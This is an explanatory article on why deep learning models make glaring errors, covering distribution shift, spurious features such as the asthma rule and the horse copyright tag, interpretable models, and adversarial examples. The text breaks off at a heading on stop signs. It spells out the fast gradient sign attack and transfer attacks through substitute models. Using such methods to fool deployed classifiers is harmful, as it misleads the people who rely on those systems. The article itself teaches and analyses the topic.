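# Why deep learning models make inexcusable mistakes: adversarial noise, spurious inputs and unusual objects

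## How a model can be right on average and absurdly wrong on one input

Deep learning is a family of methods in which a computer program learns from examples how to turn inputs into answers, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The program, called a deep network, is made of many layers of simple functions. Deep networks sort photographs, translate text, help insurers set prices and detect pedestrians in the view from a car, and on some standard tests they score as well as people do. The same networks sometimes make *inexcusable mistakes*, which are wrong answers, often given with a high stated probability, on inputs that a competent person would handle easily.

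Early cases surprised even pioneers of deep learning such as Yoshua Bengio. He took it for granted that learning systems do something stupid once in a while, but Portside quotes him as saying of these errors, "It's a type of mistake we would not have imagined would happen."

### Training and testing

In a *Nature* review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain training using the example of a program that sorts pictures into houses, cars, people and pets. Someone collects a large set of pictures and labels each with its category. The network receives each picture as an array of numbers, one or more per pixel, and outputs a score for every category. The right category should get the highest score, but before training it usually does not. A formula called the *loss* measures how far the scores are from the desired ones.

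A network's response to a picture depends on its *weights*, adjustable numbers that the review compares to knobs. A typical network in 2015 could have hundreds of millions of them. For each weight, the *gradient* gives how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Training nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, moves on to another small batch of pictures, and repeats this until the average loss stops falling. One absurd answer among a million good ones barely changes that average. Training also doesn't test whether there is a good reason for an answer, so the network can come to rely on any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

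A network with so many parameters might do well on the training pictures by memorizing them. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples, and *test accuracy* is the share of these that the trained network gets right. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls the split into training data and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

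Many networks also convert their scores into probabilities, and the probability assigned to the chosen answer is the model's *confidence*. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. For example, answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). This match isn't guaranteed, because the same weights produce the answer and the confidence, and an input that makes the answer wrong can make the confidence wrong too.

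### The assumption behind the test

Test accuracy is a good forecast of future accuracy only when future inputs come from the same source as the training and test examples. Under that condition, it can remain reliable even when the same test set is used many times. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied over a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site where teams compete to build the best predictor. Contestants had repeatedly checked their models against the same held-out examples, so they could have tuned them to the quirks of that set. Their results on a second set, which the organisers used only once, showed little sign of this.

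Outside a contest, the data a model receives often differ from the data it was trained on. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) calls it unrealistic to assume that they will match, since people keep changing the world that the data describe, and reports that performance tends to drop when a system goes from the laboratory to the field. One example is Google's flu predictor, which from 2008 estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches. It was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was, and Google dropped it in 2015. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the failure to shifts in how people searched, partly the result of Google's changes to its own product, but adds that the exact causes remain unknown.

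The change can be much more ordinary than that. In a lecture at MIT in autumn 2024, Sara Beery mentions a model that learned from street scenes in Cambridge and began to fail once there was snow on the ground. She adds that a manufacturer might update the cameras. Beery works on identifying animals in pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. When she and her collaborators moved a model from the camera locations in its training data to new ones, its score (an average over species that penalises both missed animals and false alarms) fell by about 16%. A developer who randomly splits one collection of pictures into training and test sets won't see that drop, because every location appears in both.

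### What 99.9% leaves open

Suppose the source never changes, and a model has a test accuracy of 99.9%. Over a million decisions it will make about

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 errors.

If a model is 99.9% accurate and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* decisions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for a thousand decisions and over 99% for five thousand. Anyone who runs such a model at scale should expect errors, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which inputs it will get wrong. Two models could both score 99.9% even if one failed only on scrawls that people would argue about and the other failed on a thousand perfectly clear cases.

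The figure is realistic. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used for years to test models, and that researchers consider the task "solved". The test set has 10,000 digits, so these methods still misclassify about 13.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand the 676 apparent errors their model made on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A panel of five reviewers discarded 298 of them because the model's answer was acceptable or unclear, or because the official label was wrong. That left 378 real errors and an accuracy of 97.9%. About 40% of the real errors were "major", meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. For example, the model labelled a photograph of pieces of dough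 as a jigsaw puzzle. The others were minor, such as mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees (both are big white dogs).

The same reviewers examined a second, more accurate model and found that 36% of its errors were major, a difference from the first model small enough to be chance. But they compared only two models. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used a program to sort the errors of more than 900 models, and found that the portion of errors that are severe drops markedly as accuracy rises. The larger comparison deserves more weight, so accuracy is a fair guide to how common severe errors are, though it doesn't help predict which photograph will cause one.

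Engineers distinguish *average-case* performance, how well a system does on its usual inputs, from *worst-case* performance, how badly it does on the worst input it will meet. The distinction matters more when a model takes actions as well as answering questions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that two AI agents can have the same success rate even if one always fails at the same tasks and the other fails at random. A success rate also counts a formatting error the same as a deleted database. They tested 15 models on a dozen other measures, such as whether repeated runs agree, and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy had climbed. They left safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

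The worst case can be estimated, within limits. Let F(τ) be the share of queries on which a language model's chance of producing a harmful output is at most τ. For *n* independent queries, the probability that at least one has a chance above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests this kind of forecast on 7,725 queries, made from 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each. It measures the risks on 30% of the queries and reliably predicts the worst cases in the other 70%. Both portions came from the same pool, however, so the forecast, like test accuracy, assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the measured ones.

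### Three kinds of failure

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input which somebody has chosen, by optimisation, to make the model wrong. Beery shows a photograph of a pig that a model labels correctly with 91% confidence. She then adds a faint pattern that looks like static. In fact a computer has worked out the pattern pixel by pixel from the model's own gradients, and with it the model's answer changes to some other category, possibly at higher confidence than before. To a person the two photographs look identical. (The picture that made the effect famous is of a panda.)

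A *spurious feature* is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it. For example, doctors tend to place a ruler beside a growth that already worries them, so rulers and cancer appear together in a set of medical photographs. A model trained on such a set was more likely to call a tumour malignant when the picture included a ruler. It could therefore miss a cancer that the doctor had not suspected or measured.

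An *out-of-distribution input* is a kind of input that was rare or absent in the training data. Beery's example is a self-driving car behind a truck carrying stop signs. Every sign is genuine and legible, but the car should keep driving.

Someone chose the change to the pig image, and chance would almost never produce it. The tumour photograph is ordinary and unaltered, but the model's answer depends on an irrelevant part of it, the ruler. The truck is an unfamiliar situation. An ordinary held-out test misses all three problems, for different reasons. A random sample of photographs contains no optimised noise. It does contain rulers, in the same proportion as the training data, so a model that relies on them gets a *better* score. Trucks full of stop signs are probably missing from both the training set and the test set.

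The categories can overlap. In another of Beery's examples, every handwritten 4 in the training data has a white pixel in the top left corner, and every 9 has one right next to it. The model learns to classify by the pixel's position and ignores the digit. Deliberately moving the pixel one place over is a tiny change, but it makes the model misclassify the digit because the model relies on a spurious feature.

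### What makes a mistake inexcusable

The standard is what a competent person would do with the same input. How much damage the error does is a separate matter: calling dough a jigsaw puzzle harms nobody, and it is still inexcusable, whereas a doctor's misreading of a truly ambiguous scan may cost a life and be forgivable. High confidence makes things worse, because it removes the warning that might have led someone to check. (Whether "mistake" is a fair word for an answer that follows correctly from the training data is a point on which researchers differ.)

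*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes only questions that are easy to explain and solvable with common sense or plain eyesight, and on which a failure would look absurd in such a capable system. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models of late 2026 answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. The error rates overstate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because a question was included only if some model had already failed a version of it. Still, the results fit those of *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), which found that questions easy for people tend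 to be easy for language models too, but that scaling the models up had not produced a range of easy questions on which they made no errors.

### Are people more reliable?

All this assumes a competent person who does not make mistakes. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the web forum LessWrong, roughly estimates how reliable people are. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, one decision in 10 billion is fatal, which is a reliability of 99.99999999%. The best models managed 99.9% on handwritten digits, and Redwood Research, a group working specifically on worst-case performance, had reached 99.997% with text generation. The drivers' failure rate is about five orders of magnitude lower than Redwood's. The post argues that this is the main reason self-driving cars stalled while image generators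 improved quickly, because benchmarks reward average performance and self-driving cars have to match people's worst-case performance.

The figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess, but changing it to one would remove only two of the nines.

The comparison is weak because, as Ivan Vendrov objected in a comment under the post, it sets accuracy at naming things against accuracy at avoiding catastrophe. The digit score counts every wrong label, while the driving score counts only lapses that killed someone. Vendrov thought people are probably worse than deep networks at classifying images when they have less than a second to look, but are good at acting cautiously when something puzzles them, for instance by slowing down. Another commenter, ArthurB, added that drivers can correct most bad decisions with their next one. Drivers also get help from cars and roads, which engineers build to tolerate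 sloppy steering. As a commenter called Bucky remarked, tasks that people could not do reliably would not exist in their present form.

Direct comparisons support Vendrov on the narrow point. On a shared set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the better of the two models that Vasudevan and colleagues studied scored 98.6%, against 97.4% for the best human labeller, although the human was slightly better on everyday objects (99.0% to 98.8%). People also make mistakes on questions that are meant to be simple. Nine volunteers averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning problems that includes some trick questions, and the site has since struck out its claim that people outperform every model. The post's description of driving is also dated, since Beery could point to Waymo's driverless fleets in several areas by the time of her lecture.

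Vendrov supposed that existing networks could reach 99.9999% accuracy or better on digits if they were allowed to answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2%, for example whenever confidence fell below 90%. A commenter named Ash Gray doubted that this would carry over to harder tasks, and calibration results give that doubt some support. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, about a test of expert knowledge, includes a table from May 2026 in which the four top-scoring models had calibration errors of 38% to 51%. The proposal also works only if the network has low confidence on the dangerous inputs. A driver slows down for a strange object because it looks strange, but a network may be more confident about the pig with static added than about the untouched photograph, in which case a 90% threshold would not stop it from answering.

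## Up to 2012: models whose workings could be read

Until about 2012, most prediction software relied on *classical models*, which have few adjustable weights or take inputs that people designed by hand. Someone with a little training could read the simplest of these models, see why it gave a particular answer, and change the part that was wrong. Classical models also made absurd mistakes, some of which experts caught by reading the model, while others went unnoticed for years.

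### Pricing by multiplication

To price motor insurance, a company needs to estimate how many claims a driver will make in a year. The usual tool is a *generalised linear model* (GLM), which adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through one fixed function. Suppose an ordinary driver makes 0.08 claims a year on average, or one every twelve and a half years. The model multiplies this base by 1.5 for a young driver and by 1.2 for a city address, so for a young driver in a city it predicts

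0.08 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.144 claims a year,

or about one every seven years.

The addition happens one step earlier. Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, a manual for the actuaries who set prices, give the general form as

g(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ.

Here μ is the prediction, the x's are the inputs, and the β's are weights that software estimates from past claims. The function g is called the link, and in pricing it is usually the natural logarithm. In the example, x₁ is 1 for a young driver and 0 for anyone else, and x₂ does the same for a city address. The sum is then

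ln μ = −2.526 + 0.405 + 0.182 = −1.938,

and reversing the logarithm gives e^−1.938 = 0.144. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so each weight becomes a factor in the price.

In the model, claims also vary randomly around this average, usually following a Poisson distribution. With an average of 0.144, the chance that a driver makes no claim in a year is e^−0.144, or about 87%. A year without a claim therefore doesn't show that the prediction was wrong, so an insurer has to check the prediction against the claims of thousands of similar drivers.

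Before GLMs, actuaries mostly studied one characteristic at a time, which could mislead them. If young drivers tend to own old cars, old cars will appear dangerous even when the age of the car makes no difference, and an insurer that adds a surcharge for each will charge young drivers of old cars twice for the same risk. A GLM estimates all the weights together, so it can separate the two effects if the data include enough young people in new cars and older people in old ones. According to *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (Kuo and Lupton, 2020), statisticians coined the term GLM in 1972, but actuaries took decades to adopt the method widely. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) still uses a Poisson GLM as the baseline for its newer method, on a French data set of 676,782 motor policies.

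The form of the model guarantees that the factor of 1.5 gives a young driver 50% more predicted claims than an otherwise identical older driver, wherever they live and whatever they drive. A positive weight always gives a factor above 1 and a negative weight a factor below 1, so an actuary who finds a city factor of 0.8 can see that something may be wrong. The actuary can also correct a factor by hand. Lowering the city factor from 1.2 to 1.1 cuts the predicted claims of every city driver by about 8% and leaves every rural driver's unchanged.

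These guarantees limit what the model can represent. City driving might be especially dangerous for beginners, but the model applies the same 1.2 to everyone unless the actuary adds a separate weight for young drivers in cities, known as an *interaction*.

Regulators also benefit from this openness. Kuo and Lupton describe guidance from the association of US state insurance regulators, under which reviewers should check that each input has an intuitive or demonstrable relationship to expected losses. A reviewer can check each input individually when the list is short.

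### Edges designed by hand

Unlike a driver's age, the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, because a small movement of the camera changes nearly every pixel. Researchers in image recognition therefore designed *features*, measurements that software takes from the pixels before any learning starts. A simple linear classifier then learned how much weight to give each feature.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) describes one such system in detail. The system looks for 20 kinds of object, including horses, boats and cars. It converts each photograph to greyscale and examines small patches spaced a few pixels apart. In each patch, it captures the edges by measuring how strongly the brightness changes in different directions. This produces 128 numbers per patch, called a SIFT descriptor.

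The software then compresses each descriptor to 80 numbers and compares it with a "visual vocabulary" of 256 typical patches learned from the training photographs. It records how the patches in the new photograph differ from each typical patch on average, and how widely they vary. This record is called a *Fisher vector*. The software makes one for the whole picture and one for each of seven smaller areas, then joins them into one long list. Finally, the linear classifier multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "horse" if the total for "horse" is high enough.

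Engineers knew exactly what the edge descriptor measured, since somebody had designed it, and they could print out every weight. But each of the eight areas contributes 256 × (1 + 2 × 80) = 41,216 numbers, which gives the horse classifier about 330,000 weights. One of them might apply to the variation in a single compressed edge measurement around the 112th typical patch in the bottom left quarter of the picture. Nobody can tell by looking at such a weight whether its sign is sensible. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) therefore describes the whole system as a black box in how it uses the pixels, even though its last step is as linear as the sum in a GLM.

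### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. One of the methods produced plain if-then rules, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying than other patients.

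Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because doctors considered them to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The models predicted risk from a patient's history, examination, blood tests and X-ray, but had no input for the treatment that followed, so the benefit of intensive care appeared as a benefit of asthma. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk of death.

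As with the rulers in the tumour photographs, a held-out test would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, the family to which deep networks belong. The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one set of patients, the networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a GLM that predicts probabilities. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule, and knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma input. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. A network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively. In the logistic regression, asthma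 had a negative weight, which anyone could change to zero or a positive number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which replaces each fixed weight with a curve. Risk can then rise slowly with age up to 65, say, and steeply after that. Doctors can inspect and redraw each curve. On 14,199 patients from the original project, a version that also included a few pairs of inputs reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests, which combine many decision trees (0.846). The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s project had readable models too but had not recognised either of these two patterns, so catching a bad rule in a readable model still depends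 on somebody looking at that rule and finding it odd.

Correcting the weight by hand has limits too. The data can't show how asthmatics would fare without prompt treatment, and withholding treatment to find out would be unethical, so the new weight has to come from medical judgement. Whether the weight needs correcting depends on who is using the model. The original weight is dangerous for deciding who gets a hospital bed but accurate for setting insurance premiums. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original version a good model for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get.

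### Horses and a copyright tag

The mistake in the image classifier lasted longer. Its 20 categories came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare methods. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses, for example, above other pictures. On horses, this classifier scored 80.5% and a deep network scored 81.6%, so the two seemed about equally good at recognising them.

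Bach and colleagues, several of whom later worked on the 2019 study, used layer-wise relevance propagation to see which pixels each model depended on. The method works backwards through the calculation from the model's final score, dividing that score among the pixels. The deep network's score came mainly from the horse, while almost all of the classical model's came from the bottom left corner of the picture, which contained a copyright tag.

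About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets had a tag like this. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of one photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the classifier identified the car as a horse.

The line of text was easier for the model to recognize than the animal. Horses face in different directions and appear at different sizes, whereas the tag looked much the same every time and always appeared at the bottom of the picture. The classifier also had separate weights for each area of the photograph, so it could easily give a high weight to the tag in that position.

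The same classifier recognised boats mostly by the water beneath them, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. The deep network still found evidence of a boat in the wreck's outline, but it had the advantage of earlier training on the much larger ImageNet collection. The deep network also relied on an irrelevant cue. Its input pictures were padded at the borders to make them square, and it had learned to treat the plain blue borders of many aeroplane pictures as a sign of an aeroplane.

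The researchers found the tag with a tool that they could apply just as well to a deep network; reading the weights did not reveal it. They confirmed the finding by changing the picture and running the classifier again.

### Spam filters and people who fight back

The asthma patients and the horse photographs misled their models by accident, but spammers mislead filters deliberately. By 2004 they were evading filters that learned from examples of junk mail. A simple filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ordinary mail, and blocks a message when the total weight of its words is too high.

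Suppose the limit is 2, and an advertisement contains one word with a weight of 3 and another with a weight of 1. The total is 4, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds three harmless words, each with a weight of −1, which brings the total down to 1, and the message gets through. A person who opens it sees the same advertisement with some odd words at the bottom. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this as a game in which the spammer looks for the smallest change that will fool the filter and the filter's designer tries to anticipate it.

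Readable weights help the attacker here, because they show which words to add. (Linear models later proved vulnerable to faint noise in images as well.) Credit scoring has a milder version of the problem. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) notes that FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, partly because it is easy to interpret, and that borrowers can improve one of the inputs, their debt ratio, by asking for a higher credit limit and spending no more than before. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) responds to the general worry about gaming by arguing that a system people can game was probably badly designed. If the inputs really measured creditworthiness, a person could improve the score only by becoming more creditworthy. That is a reasonable goal for a lender, but it is much harder to meet in a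 spam filter, where the sender writes the whole input.

### Are readable models good enough, and are they readable?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that decisions such as those about bail and medical treatment should use models that people can understand directly. Rudin calls the common belief that such models are less accurate a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table with columns for age or number of past arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms run on the same data differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained far more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and trying again.

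Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of three conditions holds:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
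- the person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two were about equally accurate. Clerks are also more likely to make a mistake on the long form. If they mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

A contest using data on about 10,000 loan applicants gave a similar result. Rudin reports in her 2021 slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, that her team's readable model was 73.8% accurate, compared with 73% for the best black box. Another readable entry, which asked only six questions, reached 71.8% but had an AUC of just 0.62, against about 0.80 for the other two. So a readable model has to be built well to match a black box.

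Rudin also rejects the common compromise of keeping the black box and adding a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. She also criticizes pictures that highlight the part of an image a network uses, because they don't show how the network uses it. In one example, the highlighted pictures for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The horse tag case partly answers this objection, because researchers who suspected the tag after seeing a highlighted corner could test their suspicion by removing it.

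Lipton doubts that linear models deserve their reputation for being readable. He separates several meanings of the word: that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, or that training provably settles on a single solution. Linear models, unlike deep networks, generally pass the third test. But a linear model fails the first if it has enough inputs and the second if its inputs are heavily engineered, and the horse classifier fails both.

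Even a small GLM can become hard to follow. Kuo and Lupton give an example for the average cost of a claim:

ln μ = β₀ + β₁·age + β₂·vehicle age + β₃·(vehicle age)² + β₄·age·vehicle age + β₅·male + β₆·male·age.

When the driver is a year older, the predicted cost is multiplied by e^(β₁ + β₄·vehicle age + β₆·male), which depends on the car's age and the driver's sex. The table therefore no longer contains one factor for the driver's age that a regulator could check.

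A weight can also have a clear meaning and still mislead. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes inputs such as old age. Suppose vaccination halves everyone's risk, from 20% to 10% for the old and from 4% to 2% for the young. Out of 1,000 old people 800 get vaccinated, and out of 1,000 young people 200 do. Among the vaccinated, 84 in 1,000 catch flu (80 old and 4 young). Among the unvaccinated, 72 in 1,000 do (40 old and 32 young). A model without age gives vaccination a factor of 84/72, or about 1.17, as if the vaccine caused flu, and nothing in the model shows that this is misleading. Adding age changes the factor to 0.5.

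Rudin and Lipton disagree less than their titles suggest. Rudin asks for few inputs, each with a natural meaning, and doesn't claim that every linear model is readable. Her three-condition model would pass Lipton's first two tests. For tables with few, meaningful inputs, her case is strong, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to sell a black box. Lipton's warning matters more when a model has many inputs or when somebody mistakes a weight for a cause. He also cautions against giving up accuracy for transparency without a good reason, and in image recognition, choosing transparency would soon mean losing a lot of accuracy.

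### The 2012 ImageNet result

The ImageNet contest of 2012 gave each team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five guesses for each test picture, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error rate of 15.3%. The next best entry, at 26.2%, combined several classifiers trained on Fisher vectors, the same kind of feature as in the horse classifier. The deep network's error rate was about two fifths lower, and within a few years most researchers in image recognition had switched to deep networks.

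The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks. The basic design had eight layers with about 60 million weights in all, and it took the colour values of the pixels as input instead of hand-designed measurements. Training determined the weights in every layer. Many of the patterns in the first layer were edge detectors, rather like those people had designed for years, and a person could recognise them when printed. The later layers combined these patterns in ways that nobody had chosen or named.

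Researchers in image recognition therefore gave up features whose definitions they knew and a final training step that had a single best solution. They lost far less readability than an insurer would by replacing a short table of factors with a deep network, because nobody had been able to make sense of 330,000 weights on Fisher vectors either.

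## From 2013: tiny changes to an image that reverse the answer

In 2013, the year after a deep network won the ImageNet contest, Christian Szegedy and six colleagues found that they could make similar networks misclassify a photograph by changing it so slightly that nobody could see the difference. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. Researchers have been trying to get rid of adversarial examples ever since, with partial success.

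### The discovery

Ordinary training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. Szegedy's group kept the weights fixed and adjusted the picture. Given a photograph x and a wrong category, they searched for the smallest change r for which

- the network puts x + r in the wrong category, and
- every value in x + r stays between 0 (darkest) and 1 (brightest), so that the result is still a picture.

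No formula gives the answer directly, so they used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, which starts from a guess and uses the network's gradients to improve it step by step. It was slow, but it reliably found adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that the human eye could not tell the altered ImageNet pictures from the originals.

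The researchers were even more surprised that a change computed for one network often fooled a second one with a different number of layers, or one trained on entirely different photographs. This counted against the natural explanation for adversarial examples at the time, which was that a network with millions of weights fits its training pictures well and behaves arbitrarily in the gaps between them. Two networks trained separately should have different gaps, so a change that fools one should not often fool the other.

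This property, called *transfer*, also helps attackers. Someone who can't see the weights of a company's network can train a substitute, find a change that fools the substitute, and try it on the company's network. The attack doesn't always work. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) found that adversarial examples transferred between deep networks much less often on ImageNet than earlier work on handwritten digits had suggested.

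### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, who had also worked on the 2013 study, and his co-authors found a much quicker way to compute a harmful change. Let J(x) be the loss on picture x. For each pixel value xᵢ, the gradient gᵢ gives how much the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. If the attacker adds a small amount ηᵢ to each of the n values, the new loss is approximately

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

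Suppose no value may change by more than ε. Each term in the sum depends on only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε, and where it is negative, to lower it by ε. The whole change is therefore

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ),

where ∇ₓJ is the list of all the gradients and "sign" replaces each one with +1 or −1. The network's own training software can compute these gradients in a single backward pass, so the attack costs about as much as one step of training.

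The famous demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* begins with a photograph that a network called GoogLeNet labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding a faint pattern to the photograph changes the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. The added pattern has a strength of ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. GoogLeNet labels the pattern alone "nematode" (a kind of worm) rather than "gibbon", with 8.2% confidence.

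### Why tiny changes add up

Why should such a faint pattern have such a large effect? Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear model, a plain weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker changes every input by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 in each input, the shift is

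0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.

With only 100 inputs, it is

0.01 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.01.

In a logistic regression, shifting the score by 1 can raise a probability from 50% to 73%, while shifting it by 0.01 raises it only to 50.25%. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with the same weights, changing each input by only 0.01 can shift the score by about 15. That is enough to turn 99.9% confidence in one answer into 99.9% confidence in the opposite one.

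Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less, because about half of its changes push the score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. With 10,000 inputs and weights of ±0.01, random changes of ±0.01 typically shift the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. This explains how a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on a carefully chosen pattern that is much fainter. It also means adding random noise to the training pictures is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried two versions of it on handwritten digits, the network still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

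Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear to have adversarial examples. Their most common unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network behaves linearly until some unit switches on or off. Engineers prefer such units because they make training easier. When the researchers gradually increased ε on a picture of a 4, the network's scores for the ten digits followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples were rare accidents in the gaps between training pictures, the wrong answers should have appeared and disappeared as ε increased.

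The linear account also offers an explanation of transfer. A change works if it points in roughly the same direction as the gradient, and networks trained for the same task end up with similar gradients. To test this, the researchers made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a third kind of model that behaves much less linearly, the figure was 54.3%. Combining twelve networks gave little protection. A change designed for just one of them still produced an error rate of 87.9% when all twelve decided together.

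Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain every mistake that transfers between models. Some later explanations are based on non-robust features, which are predictive but fragile patterns in the data. Others are based on the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, as in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

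### Simple models fail too

If linearity causes the problem, classical linear models should be vulnerable too, and they are. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. A change of that size is visible as grey smudges, but people can still read the digits easily.

On all ten digits, the same attack made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of images and a deep network 89.4%. The deep network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the linear classifier.

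These results undermine part of the contrast between classical and deep models. Anyone can print the weights of the logistic regression as a picture, and its training has a single best solution, but neither property protects it from tiny changes to the image. The printed weights don't look like the difference between a 3 and a 7. An insurer's pricing formula is safer mainly because it has a few dozen inputs instead of thousands, so an attacker can't add up thousands of tiny changes. The spammer who added harmless words to an advertisement used the same arithmetic on a model with a very long list of inputs.

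Deep networks even have an advantage over linear models, because they can, at least in principle, hold their answer steady around each training picture and still give different answers to different pictures. A linear model can't do this because it has to respond at the same rate everywhere. Although ordinary training doesn't require deep networks to stay steady in this way, they are able to, so Goodfellow and colleagues call it "somewhat misguided" to criticise deep networks in particular.

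The less linear model in the transfer test was a radial basis function network, which gives a confident answer only when an input closely resembles a stored pattern. Under attack it misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Rejecting low-confidence answers would have caught nearly all the errors. But such networks generalise poorly, because a digit that has moved or changed shape no longer resembles the stored pattern. The researchers tried deeper versions, and every one that resisted attack failed to fit even its training data.

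### Stop signs and a turtle

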